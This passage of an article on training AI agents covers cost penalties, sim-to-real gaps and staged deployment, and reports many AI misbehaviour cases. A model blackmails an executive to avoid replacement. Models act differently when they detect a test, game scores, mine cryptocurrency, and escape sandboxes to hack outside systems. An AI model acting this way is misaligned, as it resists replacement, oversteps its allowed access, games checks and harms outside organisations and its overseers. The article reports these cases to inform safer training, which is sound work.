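where S is 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 if it didn't, and w sets how much spending matters. The table uses a budget of $20 and w = 0.5, with illustrative costs.

| What the agent did | Simulated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on a small machine and turned it off | $4 | 0.90 |
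| Finished on a needlessly large machine and turned it off | $18 | 0.55 |
| Gave up early | $1 | −0.03 |
| Finished, but left a $5-an-hour machine on for 60 hours | $304 | −6.60 |

In training, the developer would probably cap the penalty at about −1, because a single score of −6.60 would make the differences between the other runs negligible when GRPO compares them.

Choosing w is difficult. An agent that does nothing scores 0, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds w × (expected cost / budget). With w = 0.5, a task that is likely to use the whole budget is worth trying if the agent has a better than even chance. With w = 2, no task that costs more than half the budget is worth trying, and training would teach the agent to refuse expensive work. The small model that Lin and colleagues trained to estimate budgets similarly learned to answer "impossible" every time.

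An operator who can't train the model can still use the fake account to test the limits around it. The operator could connect a spending cap to the simulated bill, have a script start 1,000 machines, and measure how much the account owes when the cap takes effect. The result is only as accurate as the simulated delay, so the operator should take that delay from the real provider's records. The agent's tokens still cost real money during any such test, which is one reason to limit the length of each episode. Wang and colleagues stopped theirs after 20 turns.

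## What do training environments fail to prevent?

A training environment can't expose a fault that depends on something missing from its copy of the real system, such as a bill that builds up slowly or a difficult customer. Some agents also behave differently when they recognise a test. The environment runs on real computers, which cost money and may be connected to other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems.

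### What the copy leaves out

Developers have to clean up an environment before they can train an agent in it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a programming agent. Before a coding task went into training, software checked that the code compiled, that all its tests ran and that a known solution passed them. Without those checks, a correct answer might get a bad score. But programmers often inherit code that doesn't compile and tests that fail for reasons unrelated to their task. An agent that has rarely practised on such code has had little chance to learn when to leave an unrelated fault alone.

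Prices and delays are also easy to leave out of a training environment. If every simulated machine starts instantly, the agent never encounters the time-outs that can lead it to rent a real machine twice.

The Alibaba team also had language models play the agent's users, a common practice that tends to make the users too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people as customers in a well-known test of customer-service agents, which normally uses a language model for that role. The simulated customers were generally more cooperative, more alike and less often frustrated or vague, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

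Automatic tests can overstate success on code as well. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so current agents in ordinary use should do better.

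Sometimes the copy is just too small, like the dummy inbox on which Summer Yue tested her email agent.

### What a clean record is worth

By the 3/n rule, 30,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000, but only for tasks like the ones in the trials. Suppose a share q of live tasks is of a kind that the trials never included. If the agent fails at rate p on familiar tasks and rate r on unfamiliar ones, its overall failure rate is

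(1 − q)p + qr

With p at 1 in 10,000, q at 2% and r at 5%, the agent fails about once in 900 tasks. Nearly all of those failures come from unfamiliar tasks, so another million failure-free trials on familiar tasks would hardly change the overall rate.

Trial results can mislead even when the trials include every kind of task. Suppose very long inboxes make up 1% of the 30,000 trials but 20% of real tasks. Even if all 300 trials with long inboxes succeeded, they would show only that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of such inboxes. Because these are 20% of the real work, the agent could still fail on one in every 500 real tasks. A tester who knows the real proportions can run more trials with long inboxes, but nobody can add trials for a kind of task they haven't thought of. That is a good reason to look at live inputs before release.

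### Agents that recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both scored higher on records of agents at work than on chats, perhaps because it is harder to invent a convincing company than a convincing question.

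A training environment can miss harmful behavior if the agent recognizes it as a test and acts differently. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive was about to have it replaced. It also learned a secret it could use to blackmail him. The researchers had the model first consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test.

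The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and the researchers had designed the scenario to provoke blackmail. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, is stronger evidence of cause and effect. Its researchers altered the models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were being tested. The models covertly broke rules less often with that thought than without it.

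Both experiments concern deception, and it's unclear whether their findings apply to spending. An agent that thinks a simulated bill is a test of thrift might spend carefully until it gets a real account. An agent might also realize the money is fictional and waste it, in which case the trial would overstate the risk of overspending on a real system.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any. If a model never mentions a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it believed the environment was real.

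### Scores that can be gamed

Training can also reinforce tricks. Suppose an environment checks only whether any rented machines are still on when the task ends. An agent could rent a thousand machines at $5 an hour, use them for ten minutes, turn them off and get full marks despite spending $833.

Alibaba's team warned that poor tests reward flawed work and penalise valid work, so a model learns to exploit the scoring instead of solving the task. The team filtered its training data in four stages. Simple rules removed malformed tool calls, an AI judge checked that the tests matched the problem, software ran each solution again, and human experts examined a sample. This filtering should catch many bad tests, but each stage checks for faults that somebody anticipated.

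OpenAI found the same problem when it investigated a model that later broke into outside systems. During one of the training runs used to produce that model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do similar things in later tests.

### Training has runaway bills too

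The 800,000 training episodes in the earlier example cost $6 million, at $7.50 each. If 1% of them get stuck in a loop and use 20 times as many tokens as usual, those 8,000 episodes add $1.14 million to the bill. If the software stops any episode that reaches three times the usual cost, they add only $120,000.

Such a tight cap can also stop useful work. The most expensive 1% of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost at least 18 times the average, and many of those sessions were presumably productive. A developer could set a higher cap for tasks known to be long, along with a separate limit on the whole run.

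A large sum may not stand out in an AI laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a researcher at the 90th percentile now uses more than $7,000 of tokens a day at list prices. That is more than the original DN42 bill, so an alarm set to catch a loss of that size would go off every day. This is another reason to give each run its own spending limit.

Alibaba's team found a different kind of waste while training ROME. The company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

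The logs showed that the agent started these actions itself. It had diverted some of the processors meant for training to mining, and in one case it had opened a remote connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of any task it had been given. The only account is the team's own, and it doesn't estimate how much computing was lost, but the team's explanation is fairly convincing because the firewall's records match the agent's.

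A spending cap could easily have missed the cryptocurrency mining, because Alibaba had already set the processors aside and a processor costs much the same whether it trains a model or mines coins. Limiting each episode's processor time would have reduced the loss. Blocking outside connections would have too, because mining earns money only if the results reach a network. In response, the team created training tasks that contained hidden security hazards, along with examples of how to finish the tasks safely.

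### When the environment leaks

A sandbox protects outsiders only if the models inside can't get out. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, several of its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and then into Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release and that had fewer safeguards than customers' models. OpenAI published a technical report and had outside advisers check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

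The choice of tasks contributed to the breach. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach. The agents rarely gave up, and when they were stuck, some tried increasingly risky methods and eventually searched other companies' systems for answers.

Most of these agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. Many kept going for days because they had read that the scoring would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring had no such check, and the extra effort didn't improve their scores. The agents knew they were in a test, and thinking about the scoring led them to do more harm, the opposite of what happened in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

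An agent in this position needs a way to report that a task is impossible without losing all credit.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how much it mattered. The alert that exposed the activity came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

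OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found. But the public record may be incomplete. Kahn reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed it.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that a "configuration error" had left the models connected to the open internet.

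PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, a developer who reviewed 30,000 runs would have slightly more than an even chance of finding none. The incidents probably weren't random, since a configuration error affects every environment that shares it, so checking each environment's connections would be a better safeguard than counting clean runs.

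### What containment costs

Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and mentions "great cost and delays" without giving a sum.

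The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. At that rate, monitoring the whole $6 million training run in the example would cost $1.2 million. That is three times the $400,000 of damage assumed earlier for training on a live system, although the $400,000 left out harm to outsiders.

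The computing allocated to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's Astra models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The cut followed early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability, which led OpenAI to restrict it to more secure systems. The breach had already caused a separate, sharp fall in July.

Researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall in Astra's. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The August restriction mostly changed which models OpenAI trained, so it is poor evidence of how much a leak slows a company down.

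The new controls didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring flagged the problem in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Charges can likewise keep growing after a spending alert.

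OpenAI paused training again. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them. The models found more weaknesses, including new routes to the internet, and OpenAI began resuming training with stronger defences.

An agent in an offline environment can't reach real websites, so it can't attack them, but it also can't practise on them. It practises on copies, which differ more from the systems where it will work than real websites do.

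Regulators may also add to the cost. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information.

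The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources say the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk, while some legal experts doubt that the law covers them. If it doesn't, it will offer little protection during research, when models have the fewest safeguards.

### Learning from live use

Some researchers want agents to learn more from the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped develop modern reinforcement learning, argue that models are running out of useful human examples and will have to learn from the results of their own actions. They want to score agents on measurable effects, such as cost, error rates or exam results, instead of a person's guess about whether an action looks good. An agent that learned from its actual bills would get information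 that most copies of real systems lack.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, and real experiments take time, which limits how fast the agent can improve.

The main weakness in the argument for training environments is that some of its best examples come from settings that a computer can copy perfectly. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself because the simulated game has the same rules as the real one. A company's customers can't be copied this way, so the first agent to learn from an expensive mistake has to make it on the real system.

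Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, avoids much of this risk by learning from actions that do little harm. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit, and nothing changes until the programmer accepts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives an example in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score of making a suggestion is

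0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This means programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) says the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours, after testing that it hasn't become worse. The company's own figures show modest gains in a comparison on live users, with 2.28% more of the model's edits staying in the code and 3.13% fewer users sending a dissatisfied reply.

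Composer also learned to game the live score. Cursor had been discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Real users supply realistic tasks, but the developer still has to turn their reactions into a score.

### From copy to full release

An operator can get some of the benefits of live use before the agent can do much damage. The table lists five steps, each giving the agent somewhat more freedom.

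| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watch real inputs without acting | Messy data and requests that the tests left out | Consequences of the agent's own actions |
| Read-only access | Wrong searches, misread results, needless checking | Harmful changes |
| Human approval of each action | Plainly bad proposals | Harm that looks routine |
| A small share of the traffic | Fairly rare failures, clashes with other software | Very rare failures, problems of scale |
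| Reversible actions under a small hard cap | Delayed effects, such as machines left on | Harm to outsiders |

In the first step, the agent receives the same requests as the staff and records what it would have done. Suppose it proposes cancelling a duplicate order that an employee decided to keep. The operator learns about the disagreement at no risk. But the employee's decision stands, so the operator can't see what the agent would have done after cancelling the order.

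Read-only access lets the agent follow up its own searches, but it can still be expensive. Almost all of Milkie Way's $72,000 bill was for reading a database. The operator should enforce the restriction through the agent's key, not just through instructions to the agent.

Human approval works badly when an agent asks for it too often. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful one about every five working days. At 20 seconds each, the reviews take more than an hour a day, and people who have approved hundreds of harmless actions tend to stop reading closely. It makes sense to ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Approval also has to come before the action, because watching was too slow to save PocketOS's database.

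The next step is to give the agent a small, random share of the real work. If a company handles 10,000 tasks a day and gives the agent 1%, the agent does 100. A month without failures would put its failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, but showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days. The tasks have to be random because if a manager picks the easy ones, the trial has the same problem as the copy. Running two versions side by side is also risky, as Knight found when it updated only seven of its eight servers.

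No company will wait 300 days, so the last step is to limit the damage a rare failure can do. The operator lets the agent make reversible changes in a separate cloud account with a hard spending cap of, say, $50, and can raise the cap as the agent's track record grows. Emails and payments need their own limits because nobody can reliably take them back.

The operator can turn what it learns at each step into new tasks for the environment. OpenAI says it uses lessons from deployment to improve its tests and safeguards "before access expands". It also found that one new model often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox in situations where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. An operator who changes the model should therefore go back to an earlier step, even if the previous model had a clean record with the same tools and permissions.
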